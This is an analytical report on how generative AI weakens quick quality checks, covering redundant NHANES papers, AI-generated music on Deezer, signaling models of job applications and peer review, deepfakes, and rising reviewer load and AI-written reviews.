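Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* that journals often fail to notice such repetition, even among published papers. They searched for papers that used data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American health survey, to link the same factor to the same health condition. They counted papers as redundant if they differed only in details such as the survey years or a slightly different age range. They found 411 redundant papers published between 2021 and July 2025. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198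 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked a measure called the oxidative balance score to chronic kidney disease. Authors often submitted matching papers at nearly the same time, and in 67 cases a journal repeated a pairing it had already published.

Maupin and colleagues attribute the surge to paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers. They concede that no one can tell from the papers alone whether a mill produced them or separate researchers had the same easy idea. The data also cover only accepted papers, so they don't show how many attempts each one took.

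A redundant paper may be correct, but repetition can make an unsound finding look well supported. Three of the papers linked low vitamin D to depression. A fuller analysis of NHANES data had found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, and the fuller analysis had two.

### Choosing the version that passes

A producer who can predict the filter's verdict can make many versions, score them privately and submit only the best. If scores vary as much across versions as across separate unsound papers, 69 versions again give an even chance of passing a filter with a 1% false-accept rate. The checker receives one submission instead of 69, so keeping a record of past rejections does not help.

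Making many versions and submitting the one that scores highest works best when the producer has a copy of the filter, such as a commercial plagiarism detector, but a rough imitation still helps. If the producer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the filter's, and both are normally distributed, the best of 69 versions by the producer's scores has about a 10% chance of passing, compared with 1% for a version chosen at random. The chosen version is no sounder than the others, and its score is high partly because the producer had many versions to choose from.

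Researchers sometimes analyze data in many ways and report the analysis that gives a significant result, which they may do unintentionally. At the usual significance threshold, 5% of tests of false hypotheses give a significant result, so 14 independent tests have a better than even chance of producing at least one. The latest NHANES survey has over 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If none of the pairs were really linked, testing them all would still yield about 12,000 significant results.

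Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, studied papers that used NHANES survey data to link a single factor to a health condition. They searched two databases for titles with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional", then read the papers and excluded those that analyzed several factors together, which left 341. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by early October. Free software packages that download and analyze the survey data had made such papers easy to produce, and generative AI could help with the writing.

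Of the 341 papers, 28 each reported a different study of depression. Researchers had tested each result as if it were the only one. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of hypotheses grows, and 15 of the 28 results lost their statistical significance. The correction counted only the 28 published hypotheses, so it was lenient if researchers had tested others without reporting them. A result that fails the correction may still be true, but the evidence for it is weak. For example, one of the 15 linked depression to physical activity, and another paper's result on physical activity easily passed.

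The team also found signs that authors had been selective about which data they used. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available survey years, often without giving a reason. Data existed for 1999 to 2020, but of two papers that linked the measure to diabetes, one used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other used data from 2017 to 2020. Authors can have legitimate reasons for such choices, and the team could not tell which authors had tried several periods before settling on one.

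Suchak and colleagues' counts show a surge of formulaic papers, and the depression results suggest that many of them rest on weak evidence. The researchers did not measure how many of the papers used AI or claim that any individual paper came from a paper mill. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* found a similar pattern in nine health datasets, with publications rising well above the earlier trend and showing signs of following a template. The rise began in 2023 for NHANES but in 2024 or 2025 for some others, perhaps because producers discovered the datasets at different times.

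Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, later announced they would no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. Maupin and colleagues warned that such rules may have sent weak papers elsewhere without reducing their number.

### AI-generated music on Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer has run a detector on each day's new tracks since January 2025, giving it one of the longest records of AI-generated submissions. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the detector misses about two in 1,000 fully AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. If those rates are right, the detector's errors barely affect the daily counts.

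The AI-generated share of music uploaded to Deezer was about 10% in January 2025 and 18% that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The table gives later figures from Deezer (2025), The Next Web and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Month | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all tracks | Other tracks a day |
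|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

Between November and April, the number of AI-generated tracks rose by half while the number of other tracks hardly changed. By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

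Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening. Deezer attributes this partly to its policy of removing AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and playlists, so we can't infer much from the small share about how much people would otherwise listen to them.

Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalog. Fraudsters upload many tracks and use automated accounts to play them, which earns a share of the royalties. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to a scheme with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and more than $8 million in royalties. The royalties came to at most about $40 a song, which would not cover a studio recording but is far more than the near-zero cost of generating a song with AI.

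The 85% is a share of plays, not tracks, so a few heavily played tracks could account for most of the fraud. Many other AI-generated tracks may be songs that few people have heard, and some have real listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Some of them probably didn't know it, since 74% of streaming users in the accompanying eight-country survey thought they had none.

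## Why quick checks lose their power

A quick check works only if sound and unsound items tend to look different. Sound and unsound writing usually did, because fluent, detailed and correctly formatted text took time and skill to produce, and people who put in that time usually knew something about the subject. An editor short of time could learn a good deal from the prose alone. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, scientific authorship was a "costly signal of seriousness".

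A costly signal is a feature that helps a checker tell strong producers from weak ones because it is harder for the weak ones to supply. It doesn't have to be useful in itself. For example, a well-written cover letter can help an employer judge a programmer, even if the employer has no other use for the letter.

### When a signal separates strong from weak

The economist Michael Spence worked out when such signals are informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. A degree can help these employers even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less productive people find it harder to earn one. The same reasoning applies to a job application that the applicant has carefully tailored to the job. Only strong applicants will send one if

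cost to a strong applicant < reward for being taken as strong < cost to a weak applicant

Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak programmers apply for similar jobs. A strong programmer's work is worth $200 to an employer and a weak one's is worth $100, and competition forces employers to pay whatever they expect the work to be worth. Tailoring an application takes $40 worth of a strong applicant's time and $160 worth of a weak applicant's, because the weak one struggles to understand the job. Applicants whom employers believe to be strong earn $100 more. Strong applicants therefore gain $60 by tailoring and weak ones would lose $60, so only strong applicants do it. An employer who sees a tailored application can be certain it came from a strong programmer.

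Now suppose a writing tool halves both costs, to $20 and $80. If employers still paid $200 for every tailored application, all the weak applicants would send one too, and employers would pay less once they found out that many of these applicants were weak. The market settles when 25 of the 100 weak applicants tailor their applications. Of the 125 tailored applications, 80% then come from strong programmers, so employers pay $180. That is $80 more than they pay for an untailored application, which is what tailoring costs a weak applicant.

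If both costs halve again, everyone tailors. Employers pay everyone $150, and the applications tell them nothing.

| Cost to strong applicant | Cost to weak applicant | Strong applicants who tailor | Weak applicants who tailor | Weak share of tailored applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $160 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $20 | $80 | 100% | 25% | 20% |
| $10 | $40 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An employer who accepts only tailored applications is using a filter. As tailoring becomes easier, the filter's sound-pass rate *s* stays at 100%, but its false-accept rate *a* rises to 100% too. By the filter formula, the share of bad applications is then the same after filtering as before.

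In every row, tailoring costs a weak applicant four times as much as it costs a strong one. But it no longer works as a signal, because the weak applicant's cost has become small compared with the reward. Applicants can't stop tailoring, since employers would take an untailored application as a sign of weakness. Strong applicants end up with $140 after costs instead of $160, and weak ones with $110 instead of $100.

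Cunningham sketches a looser version, in which a reader sees only the sum of an item's quality and its polish. Better books tend to have better covers, so the sum is a good guide to quality until polish becomes easy to produce. The argument holds only if polish varies for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as who has the better writing tool. If everyone's polish rose to the same level, any remaining differences in the sum would come from quality.

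### Tailored job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested Spence's idea on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers bid for them. Employers there have little choice but to judge quickly, because they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin told the Tuck School of Business in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

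The study covers about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to grade applications on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. The other four were about general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, but applicants got no credit for them if the application was nearly identical to another they had submitted. The website also recorded how long each applicant took between opening the job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

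In that period, the applications worked as Spence's condition predicts. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Each applicant scored higher on the applications they spent longer on. Workers with higher scores were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

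By the spring of 2024, an increase of one standard deviation in score was worth only $14.85, even though scores had become more spread out and the increase now took more points. The effect on hiring per point had fallen by almost two thirds. Scores also no longer predicted five-star ratings. By then, Freelancer.com had added its own AI writing tool. Applications written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT. Applicants who spent longer on applications written with the tool got lower scores. The time an applicant spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see it.

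The wider spread of scores shows that the applications still differed. Employers could still tell a tailored application from a generic one, but they could learn little from the difference about who would do good work.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the data from before ChatGPT. They inferred workers' abilities from their bids and the effort they put into applying, then simulated the same market without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible details were a poor substitute for applications, explaining only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers therefore chose more by price, which hurt able workers because they tended to have higher costs. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost little because the lower wages made up for hiring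 weaker workers.

These hiring figures are for a market where the signal is completely lost. The real market hadn't reached that point, since employers were still willing to pay something for a better application. The figures also depend on the model's assumptions about how workers choose their bids. The finding about five-star ratings after ChatGPT is based on only 1,659 hires.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters, with partly similar results. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written without it.

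### Polished writing in science

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in research papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, the biology website bioRxiv, and SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences and law.

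To find AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the words in the two versions. They then flagged later abstracts whose wording resembled the rewritten ones. They counted an author as an AI user from their first flagged paper onward and compared the author's output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. By this measure, adopting AI was associated with a 36% increase in output on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

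The team next asked whether sophisticated writing was still a sign of good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word. Their rough measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. This reversal appeared on all three websites, and the team also found it for promotional language.

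Many of the preprints had had only a few months to get published, so the researchers also examined all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Using the referees' scores, they found the same reversal.

An editor could treat complex writing as a warning sign in papers known to be AI-assisted. In other papers it tends to be a good sign, so when the editor doesn't know which papers are AI-assisted, the two signals partly cancel out.

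The study doesn't establish that AI caused either pattern. Authors entering a productive period have more chances to be flagged, which could inflate the estimated effect on output. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily. If careful authors remove the most elaborate phrases, complex wording in a flagged paper may partly reflect carelessness. The models these authors used were also much weaker than today's.

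Some evidence suggests that an experienced editor's first reading can still work. *More Versus Better* (2026), by the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*, reports that submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release while the quality of the writing fell. AI-generated text accounted for nearly all of both changes. The journal's figures, quoted in Mark Carrigan's blog post *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published*, show that the editors' rate of rejecting papers without consulting referees was nearly 30 percentage points higher when more than 30% of a paper was AI-generated. They invited authors to revise only 3.2% of the papers that were at least 70% AI-generated, but more than three times that share of papers with little AI text.

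The editors probably didn't know which papers were AI-generated, so they seem to have responded to the papers' weaknesses. Papers with 15% to 30% AI text did slightly better than those with less. Light use of AI may therefore have helped some authors, either by improving their papers or just by making them look better.

Other checkers have used style in the opposite way, treating typical chatbot style as a sign of no effort. A moderator of one online forum, who had a few minutes to judge each newcomer's post, relied on that style to spot machine-written posts. In 2025 the moderator reported that spotting them had become much harder within a month or two. Users can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual style, although another forum member doubted that a simple instruction would fool an experienced reader for long. Automatic detectors of AI text, which a later section covers, also have to keep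 up with changing writing styles.

### Asking for more work

In the programmer example, employers could try to restore the signal by raising their standards. Once an application took only a quarter of the original effort, they could demand applications four times as demanding. Weak applicants would again find that applying took too much effort, but employers might have four times as much to read.

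In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models this problem mathematically for peer review. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal's editor does not. The editor can see each paper's scope, or how much it attempts, and uses this to decide how deeply referees should examine it. Researchers want a thorough review because they value the contribution it establishes. Achim calls the total of these contributions verified knowledge.

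An hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge when the paper is strong, so the editor would like to direct more scrutiny to strong papers. A larger scope can identify them only if weak researchers don't find it worthwhile to produce one too. This requires that

a weak researcher's gain from the strong papers' review ≤ the extra cost of producing a strong paper's scope

Even before papers become easier to produce, the editor maintains this separation by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Giving strong papers more scrutiny would make imitating them more attractive to weak researchers, and the extra scrutiny of weak papers keeps their authors content to submit them as they are.

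When technology reduces the effort needed to produce a paper of a given scope, the right side of the condition shrinks. The editor can restore it by demanding a larger scope from strong researchers. In one of Achim's examples, the effort rises with the square of the paper's scope. If technology cuts the effort at every scope to a hundredth, a paper must have ten times the scope to take as much effort as before. If review time grows in proportion to scope, as it roughly does in another part of the model, examining the paper to the same depth takes about ten times as long.

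Achim proves that an editor who keeps a fixed gap between the rewards for strong and weak papers will eventually need more reviewer time than any finite supply can provide. The editor can instead narrow the gap, but reviewers will then spend more of their time on weak papers.

Once papers take little enough effort to produce, even the best compromise can't make the reviewers' time more productive. The editor's only obstacle then is that weak researchers might imitate strong ones. Any rules that still deter imitation would also have deterred it slightly earlier, when it took more effort, so the editor could have used the same rules then and verified just as much. Further technological progress therefore gives the editor no useful new options and may take some away.

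The loss can then grow because reviewers are volunteers. In the model, they give less time when they expect an hour of reviewing to produce less verified knowledge. If 1% more reviewer time would produce 0.5% more verified knowledge, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time given, the reduction in reviewers' time makes the loss of knowledge a third larger.

Past some level of technology, the supply of reviewer time and the amount of verified knowledge therefore stop rising and may fall. In one example Achim computed, the scope required of strong researchers rises and then falls, until the editor treats strong and weak researchers alike. Verified knowledge then levels off, because the editor can't distinguish between the two groups any less. Under an additional assumption about which papers are quickest to review, the editor never treats everyone alike, and the decline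 continues.

The result reverses if the editor can observe the quality of the work. Easier production then never reduces reviewer time or verified knowledge and can increase both, because it makes more ambitious work worthwhile and nobody can gain by imitation. Since the number of researchers is the same in both versions, the decline comes from the editor's inability to tell strong work from weak, not from a larger number of papers.

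Achim's model provides a possible mechanism but no estimate of when the threshold would be reached or how large the decline would be. It also assumes that AI makes papers easier to produce but no quicker to review. Even if verified knowledge falls, society could still benefit overall because research takes fewer resources to produce.

### Recordings

Video recordings have been persuasive for a similar reason. Anyone could write that a mayor had taken a bribe, but it was hard to make a convincing film of it unless it had happened. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) notes that people trust video and audio partly because faking them has been so expensive and slow. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with machine learning, are cheaper to produce.

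The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes also reduce the amount of information videos carry. He used the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing the event's probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mayor took a bribe. If the mayor did, there is a 20% chance a video of it will emerge. If not, there is a 0.1% chance somebody will release a convincing fake. Someone who sees a video should then be about 96% sure the mayor took the bribe.

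If the chance of a fake rises to 5%, the viewer should be only 31% sure that the mayor is guilty. If it rises to 20%, a video is equally likely whether or not the mayor is guilty, so the viewer should be 10% sure, the same as before seeing it. This applies to genuine videos too, because the viewer can't tell them from fakes. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, similarly argues that fakes can deprive people of knowledge even when what they believe is true.

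Replying to Fallis in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) granted that deepfakes may make people more likely to accept something false, but argued that the threat could still be negligible. In the example, doubling the chance of a fake from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the viewer's confidence only from 96% to 92%. The threat therefore depends largely on how common convincing fakes are compared with genuine recordings of the same kind of event, and low production costs alone don't determine how many fakes people will make.

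### Good work in poor prose

Judging research by how fluently it was written was unfair even when it was informative. A good researcher who writes badly, or in a second language, can look weaker than a mediocre one who writes well. On this view, AI removes an obstacle that had little to do with the quality of the research.

Kusumegi and colleagues found some support for this. Among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, adopting AI was associated with an increase in output of about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases were 40% on bioRxiv and 46% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and the extra papers may not be good. But the gap suggests that the work of writing in English had been limiting many researchers' output.

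*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) argues that journals should judge papers by their quality and not by whether the authors used AI. Its analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles suggests that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship, though the authors acknowledge that their results don't prove the science is better. Journals had already accepted all of these articles, so the sample leaves out papers that editors and referees rejected.

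How unfair the old cues were depends on what checkers looked for. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert found that employers would pay more for a tailored application but not measurably more for general qualities, including clear English. The signal that weakened there was mostly evidence that the applicant had considered the particular job. Even so, someone who reads the job description in a second language may need longer to tailor an application. Galdin and Silbert also acknowledge that other researchers found evidence against the signaling explanation in a similar setting.

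AI can even make a quick check more accurate. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in a model that giving applicants access to AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. If AI mainly helps weak applicants catch up, the evaluator learns less, but if skilled applicants benefit more, differences in skill become easier to see.

In the filter formula, the output bad share depends on *a*/*s*, so AI improves a check if it raises the sound-pass rate by a larger proportion than the false-accept rate. Suppose a journal receives equal numbers of sound and unsound papers, and its check on writing accepts 45% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 40% of the accepted papers are unsound. If AI raises these rates to 90% and 40%, because many sound papers had failed only because of their English, the unsound share falls to 31%. If it raises them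 to 90% and 85%, the unsound share rises to 49%. In both cases the check becomes fairer to researchers who submit sound papers, since twice as many of those papers pass.

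## What happens when checkers run out of time

When quick checks stop working, more items need a full check. The load on a checker compares the work that arrives with the time available:

load = items arriving per week × hours per full check / hours available per week

Suppose an editor has 40 hours a week for checking and each item takes three hours. Ten items need 30 hours, so the load is 0.75 and the editor can check them all. If 25 items arrive, they need 75 hours and the load is almost 1.9.

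If the editor lets the unfinished work pile up, the backlog grows by 35 hours a week. After ten weeks it reaches 350 hours, and a new item waits almost nine weeks. If arrivals then drop back to ten a week, the editor has ten spare hours a week and needs 35 weeks to catch up.

The editor could instead check as many items as time allows, which is 53% of them. Suppose ten of the 25 are sound and the editor picks at random which ones to check. If the editor rejects everything unchecked, only about five sound items a week get in, even though every check is correct. If the editor accepts everything unchecked, all ten sound items get in, along with seven unsound ones.

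The editor could instead spend 1.6 hours on every item and make more mistakes. If each unsound item contains one error and the editor examines 53% of each item, seven unsound items again get in. If each contains two errors in unrelated places, the editor misses both only 22% of the time, and about three get in. Partial checks of everything work better than full checks of half the items when unsound items tend to contain several errors.

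The load would be the same if all 25 items were sound, and some would still have to wait, go unread or get a hurried check. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, the bioinformatics researcher Stephen Turner (2026) describes a journal that rejected a paper without assessing it because submissions had risen dramatically and its reviewing capacity had not kept pace. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for PLOS Computational Biology alone in the previous six months and was declining more requests than ever.

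### When most claims go unchecked

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses nearly the same ratio and calls it verification pressure. The paper adjusts the time a check takes for how much of the question it settles, so a three-hour check that settles only half the question counts as six hours. In the paper's model, reviewers verify everything when the ratio is at most 1. When it is higher, they verify a fraction equal to one divided by the ratio and judge the rest by appearance.

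You et al. derive a formula for the correlation between a conference's scores and the true value of its papers. If errors in judging by appearance vary as much as true value does, a load of 1.875 lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.91. But the formula gives each paper a blend of a verified and an unverified score. If reviewers instead verify some papers fully and others not at all, as the model's description suggests, the correlation falls to 0.83.

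The model also covers authors, who divide their effort between getting the result right and making the paper look good. Effort on appearance helps only when nobody verifies the paper, so it becomes more attractive as the load rises. Past a certain point, a self-interested author puts no effort into getting the result right. This point does not depend on how accurate the conference's scores currently are, so a respected conference could reach it without visible warning. However, the model omits penalties for errors discovered later, which in practice give many authors a reason to be careful.

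### The feedback loop

An overloaded checker may also attract more items. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models how this could happen at scientific journals.

In the basic model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of a community's papers, and a less selective journal publishes the rest. Each author has one paper and a rough idea of how good it is. Authors submit to the elite journal if the chance of acceptance times the reward outweighs the downside of submitting, which includes the delay if the paper is rejected. Referees give each paper a score equal to its true quality plus random noise, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

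If referees are accurate, someone with a mediocre paper has little chance and doesn't submit. If referees are noisy, the paper might get a lucky score, so submitting becomes worthwhile. In one of Bergstrom and Gross's examples, the journal publishes 20% of papers and the reward is five times the cost. Solving their equations shows that 44% of authors submit if referees make no errors, 55% if the noise in referees' scores is as large as the variation in quality between papers, and 66% if the noise is twice as large as that variation.

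If a higher load makes reviews noisier, it creates a feedback loop, because noisier reviews encourage more long-shot submissions, which add to the load. Bergstrom and Gross expect reviews to become noisier because editors must either ask their best referees to do more or turn to less suitable ones.

Bergstrom and Gross emphasize the growing career rewards of publishing in top journals. But only the ratio of reward to cost matters in their model, so lowering the cost of submission has the same effect as raising the reward. In one of their examples, the noise in reviewing equals 0.25 plus the square root of the share of papers under review. If no papers are rejected before review, 54% of authors submit at the original cost. Halving that cost would raise the share to 74% if the noise stayed the same, but the extra papers make reviewing noisier, so the share settles at 76%.

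The loop therefore adds only about two percentage points to a rise of 20. Every 100 extra submissions make reviewing noisy enough to attract about 12 more, and those attract one or two more. The model's tipping point is where 100 extra submissions attract at least another 100, because submissions would then keep rising until every author submitted. In *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Bergstrom and Gross considered this unlikely under reasonable assumptions.

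Even a weak feedback loop can prolong the effects of a temporary flood of submissions. Reviewing stays noisy for a while after the flood ends, so authors keep submitting more long shots than they did before it. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that this might help explain why a change in reviewers' behavior after the COVID-19 pandemic has lasted so long.

Adding more elite journals also increases referees' workload, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Only authors with papers in the best 20% then submit, and they keep trying until they are accepted. Refereeing therefore affects which papers get published only by making the odds of acceptance poor enough to discourage everyone else from submitting.

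In the model, each paper's quality is fixed, but real authors decide how much work to put in, and they may put in less if they expect a careless review.

### Measuring the noise

The strength of the loop depends on how much a higher load increases the noise. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) estimated this using public review scores for about 35,000 papers from the machine learning conference ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

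In 2025, referees' scores for the same paper typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Averaging several scores cancels out some of this noise. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of referees, about four per paper, gives a noise of about 0.6 points in the average score.

The noise in referees' scores was 0.5 points in 2017. The conference then grew from 489 papers to 11,513. Leaving out 2020, when referees disagreed unusually often, Tang and colleagues found that noise grew roughly as the number of papers to the power 0.06. At that rate, doubling the number of papers would increase the noise by about 4%.

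They consider this a lower bound, partly because ICLR went from about three referees per paper to about four, which hid some of the increase. Disagreement between individual referees, which that change doesn't affect, rose by about 7% for each doubling between 2017 and 2025. This is still a small effect, but ICLR also recruited many more referees as it grew, so we can't tell from its history what would happen if the same referees had to review twice as many papers.

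Tang and colleagues proposed rejecting some papers by lottery before review. Their main calculations assume that noise is proportional to the number of papers reviewed raised to the power of 8, a value they describe as illustrative. Reviewing 10% fewer papers would then reduce the noise by 57%. With the ICLR estimate of 0.06 as the power, the reduction would be less than 1%.

They also cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. In 2014, two separate review panels disagreed about roughly a quarter of submissions. In 2021, with five times as many submissions, the rate was the same.

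So far, there is little evidence that growth has made reviewing much noisier. But these measurements record only disagreement between referees, so they could miss a decline in review quality. If hurried referees all overlook the same flaw, they will still give similar scores.

### Submissions and reviewers

Journals are receiving more papers. Achim cites publishers' annual reports showing that Elsevier received over 4.2 million submissions in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, and that Springer Nature's total grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Submissions to arXiv rose by 14.3% to 284,486, before the faster growth of 2026 described earlier. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Submissions can grow faster than publications because a rejected paper counts again each time its author submits it to another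 journal.

Growth in journal submissions has continued to speed up in 2026. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports figures from ScholarOne, a submission system that Dahl manages and many journals use. First-quarter submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before.

AI probably contributed, but none of these figures measures how much. ICLR was already growing fast. The number of papers in Tang and colleagues' data rose by an average of 47% a year from 2017 to 2023, and authors submitted papers for the 2023 conference before ChatGPT was released. Growth over the next two years was only slightly faster, averaging 53% a year.

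Dahl found that submissions rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. People may be sending low-effort, AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them, or researchers in growing fields may be finding new places to publish. Dahl's data can't separate the two explanations. We would also expect some of the difference by chance, because journals chosen for their low numbers in one year will include some that just had a slow year.

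Editors are also rejecting more papers without sending them to referees. From 2022 to 2025, these rejections rose by 72% at ScholarOne journals, while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%. Editors made 1.69 of them for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Dahl uses this as a rough sign that submissions are getting worse. But an editor who is short of referees may also reject papers that would once have gone to review, as Turner's experience illustrates.

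Finding referees has become harder too. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), researchers accepted 43% of ScholarOne journals' invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, says editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each review they secure. For every 100 invitations, they spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never reply.

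This decline began long before generative AI. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Bergstrom and Gross suggest several older causes. Publications have grown faster than university faculty, more researchers are on short-term contracts, and an emailed invitation is easier to ignore than a handwritten one.

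Although the share of invitations that reviewers accept fell from 43% to 22%, invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number accepted stayed about the same or rose. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers also grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. These figures suggest that the average person in the pool accepts up to a third fewer invitations than in 2018. The total number accepted has at least held steady, but submissions have grown a great deal.

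Some refusals may also occur because editors invite the wrong people. Silverchair found that the methods editors use most to find referees have the lowest acceptance rates, and that personal relationships have the highest. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are more likely to accept than those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Western Europe. Journals could therefore get more reviews from the existing pool.

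### Reviews written by AI

Checkers who are short of time can use text generators too. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI for peer review tasks. Those tasks could range from correcting grammar to generating the whole review, and NISO notes that most journals give reviewers no guidance on using AI.

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, analyzed the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. It found less AI text in the submitted papers, classifying 61% as mostly human-written and only 9% as more than half AI-generated.

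Pangram's detector sorts each text into one of five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a control, the company ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. Pangram reported that, in testing, the detector never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text.

Reviews that combine human judgment with AI writing are harder to classify. A referee might read the paper closely, write rough notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into a review. A detector could correctly label the text fully AI-generated even though the referee judged the paper. The 21% may therefore overstate how many referees left the whole review to AI.

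ICLR later described its response in a retrospective of its 2026 review process. The organizers ran two detectors on every review and reported those that both flagged as entirely AI-generated to the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers. Area chairs were to consider these flags alongside other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. The conference said it would stop using reviewers whose reviews were repeatedly flagged as low quality. It had also warned that reviewers who submitted false claims or invented references might have their own papers rejected.

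An AI-generated review can be accurate, and a later section looks at AI as an openly used reviewer. But when reviewers may be using AI without disclosing it, a detailed review no longer shows that somebody has read the paper. It becomes another plausible item that the area chair has to check. Dahl gives the example of an author who unknowingly submits an invented citation and a referee who uses AI because there is no time to read carefully, so that neither may ever find the mistake.

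### Checking as the limit on a whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning from journals to the whole economy. They argue that as automation gets cheaper, verification becomes the limit on how much people can produce. Achim presents the peer review model from the previous section as a formal version of this argument for science.

Suppose a worker spends ten hours producing each item and two hours checking it. In a 40-hour week, the worker completes about three items. If AI reduces the production time to almost nothing, the worker can complete 20. After that, better production tools make no difference, but halving the checking time would double output to 40.

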